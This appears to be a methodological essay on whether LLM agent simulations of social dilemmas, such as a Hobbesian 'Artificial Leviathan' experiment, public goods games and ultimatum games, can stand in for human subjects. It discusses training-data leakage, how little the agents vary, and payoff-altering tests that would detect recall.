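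The defence of the naming game applies poorly to the Leviathan experiment, because Hobbes's story has a famous ending, whereas the literature doesn't indicate which of two arbitrary words a group should choose. Flint Ashery and colleagues make the same distinction. They suspect that leakage may spoil tests with the ultimatum game, in which people are known to reject unfair offers. In their informal trials in early 2024, most of the models they questioned gave the existing literature as the basis for their choices. The Leviathan experiment is more like the ultimatum game than the naming game.

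### Human totals from unlike individuals

Even when models don't recall what they have read, a simulated society can match the human average for the wrong reasons. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* compares simulations with a large experiment in which people played the prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours in a network. For each neighbour, a player earned 7 units if both cooperated, 10 for defecting against a cooperator, and nothing otherwise. The researchers tried nine models on a grid of 625 agents and chose a version of Llama 4 because it came closest to the human average.

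Its agents reproduced the early fall in cooperation and the later levelling off. On the grid, they cooperated 29.1% of the time, compared with 36.8% for people. Cooperation rates also varied less among the agents, with a standard deviation of 0.069 against 0.170 for people. In a game of 50 rounds, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of √(0.291 × 0.709 / 50) ≈ 0.064 among identical agents that each cooperated with a probability of 0.291. If the game was about that long, the agents may hardly have differed in their tendency to cooperate.

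The gap was much smaller on an uneven network, where some agents had many more neighbours than others (0.148 against 0.158). This suggests that the agents differed from one another mainly when their positions in the network differed. Replacing a fifth of the agents with ones that chose at random made the fluctuations in cooperation on both fixed networks more like those seen in people, but the remaining agents still did not respond to their neighbours' choices as people do.

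In the last ten rounds of one session without a government in Duffy and Kim's experiment, five people preyed every time, one always produced, and the other four switched between the two. Ten identical agents that each preyed 71% of the time would have the same average rate of predation but include no committed predators or producers. Hobbes's argument about the peaceful farmer depends on this mixture, because a farmer among near-identical agents could learn what his neighbours are like by examining himself.

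Models' averages can also match people's at the start of a game but differ by the end. Bin Tareaf ran 12 open-weight models through several classic games and set limits in advance for what would count as agreement with human data. In one game, four players repeatedly decide how much to put into a shared fund. People typically contribute about half of their points at first and near 15% by the end. Eight of the 11 models with complete data started within ten percentage points of the human level, but none ended that close. Seven contributed more at the end than at the start. The contributions of a simple program that matches what others give fell from 48% to 7%, much closer to the human pattern.

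His results on punishment bear on Hobbes's claim that covenants need the threat of force to hold. People contribute more when they can pay to punish those who don't. Of the nine models that could be compared, four contributed less in the final round when punishment was available, one of them by 53 percentage points. Contributions tended to fall furthest in the models that spent most on punishing. These were fairly small models that ran on a single graphics card, and larger ones may respond differently. Still, researchers who add a punishing sovereign to a society of such agents cannot assume the agents will react as human subjects do.

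### Evidence about people and evidence about AI agents

Researchers can use an experiment like *Artificial Leviathan* to learn about people, with the agents as stand-ins, or to learn about the agents themselves, which increasingly deal with one another on behalf of users and businesses. In *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) argue for studying societies of AI agents as a subject of their own, including how agents collude, form norms and concentrate resources.

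For this purpose, the models' training text is one of the causes of their behaviour and does not contaminate the experiment, because agents outside the laboratory were trained on Hobbes too. If a familiar description makes agents submit to a stronger agent, that would be worth knowing even if people would never do the same.

| Objection | As evidence about people | As evidence about AI agents |
|---|---|---|
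| The model may be recalling Hobbes | Serious, because recall can look like human judgment | Minor, because other agents have similar memories |
| Agents vary less than people | Serious | A finding about the agents |
| The stakes are simulated | Serious | Serious if the agents will handle real money |
| The prompt asks for glory and distrust | Serious | Serious, unless real agents get similar instructions |
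| The program makes submission permanent | Serious | Serious, unless a real platform has such a rule |
| The model has been retired | Minor if it behaved like people | Serious, because newer agents may behave differently |

So the leakage objection doesn't apply to the second use, but those about prompts and rules still do. The second use also has its own requirements. Lee and colleagues propose that a genuine agent society needs individual objectives, shared rules, autonomy, and a large population with lasting interactions. The Leviathan agents have individual objectives and shared rules, but their autonomy is limited, especially after they concede, and nine agents are far too few. Lee and colleagues think no existing system fully meets all four conditions.

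Under their account of autonomy, Lee and colleagues would call trading programs that carry out fixed strategies a society of the firms that wrote the strategies, even if the programs interact constantly. By the same reasoning, when a subordinate lets its superior take everything, that reflects a decision by Dai and colleagues, whose program gives it no chance to refuse. The subordinate's decision whether to rob a fellow subordinate is better evidence about the agent.

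### A test for recall

The first step would be to disguise the experiment's link to Hobbes. The agents could be nine delivery companies with warehouses instead of land. They could "claim" one another's stock instead of robbing, and "join" a stronger company instead of conceding. The prompt would not mention glory, peace or the commonwealth. In separate conversations, the experimenter would ask the model whether the setup resembles any theory. Another version would name Hobbes, to see how much an explicit reminder changes the results.

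If the disguised societies behaved like the originals and the model did not mention Hobbes, recall would be a less likely explanation. A difference would be harder to interpret, because even trivial changes to a prompt affect some models. In Bin Tareaf's prisoner's dilemma, swapping the order of the two listed actions cut one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points. The experimenter would need several disguises, to check whether the disguised societies behave more like one another than like the original. Barrie and Törnberg doubt that disguise can work at all, since a model may recognise the structure of a game whatever names are used.

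A stronger test changes the payoffs so that the remembered answer is wrong. Bin Tareaf did this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split 100 points and the other accepts or rejects. Normally a rejection leaves both with nothing, and people tend to reject offers below about a third of the points. He changed the rules so that a player who rejected an offer got 40 points, which made it profitable to reject anything lower. He showed every model the same offers, from 10 to 50 points.

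Only one of the 12 models set its limit correctly, and it was the only one trained to reason at length. Qwen3-32B rejected offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37. That limit is close to the human one, but it loses points under the new rules. Qwen3-8B accepted everything, even 10 points when rejecting the offer would have earned it 40. A model can therefore calculate, follow a familiar pattern, or fail to respond to the incentive at all, and an overall rejection rate would not distinguish these cases.

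The decision to concede could be studied the same way. Suppose a robber attacks every day, wins half of the fights, and takes 2 units of food each time it wins. A victim that resists loses an average of 1 unit a day. If it concedes, the fights stop, but it gives the robber a fixed amount of food each day as tribute. The prompt would include these facts and the statement that only food matters. The victim should concede when the daily tribute is below 1 unit and resist when it is above.

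The experimenter would test tributes from 0.25 to 2 units, then repeat the series with a robber that wins only a quarter of its fights. An agent that compares expected losses should lower its limit to 0.5 units. An agent that had only learned that the weak submit to the strong would concede almost any tribute, so its limit would not change.

Under Duffy and Kim's payoffs, a whole society could be set up so that it should be peaceful without a ruler. An experimenter could give ten agents the same payoff table, fix defence at 80% by rule, and include no government. Producing then earns more than preying, however many others prey. An agent that follows the payoffs will produce, while one that expects a war of all against all wherever nobody rules will prey. Running the same version with people would show whether they also mistakenly prey when producing earns more.
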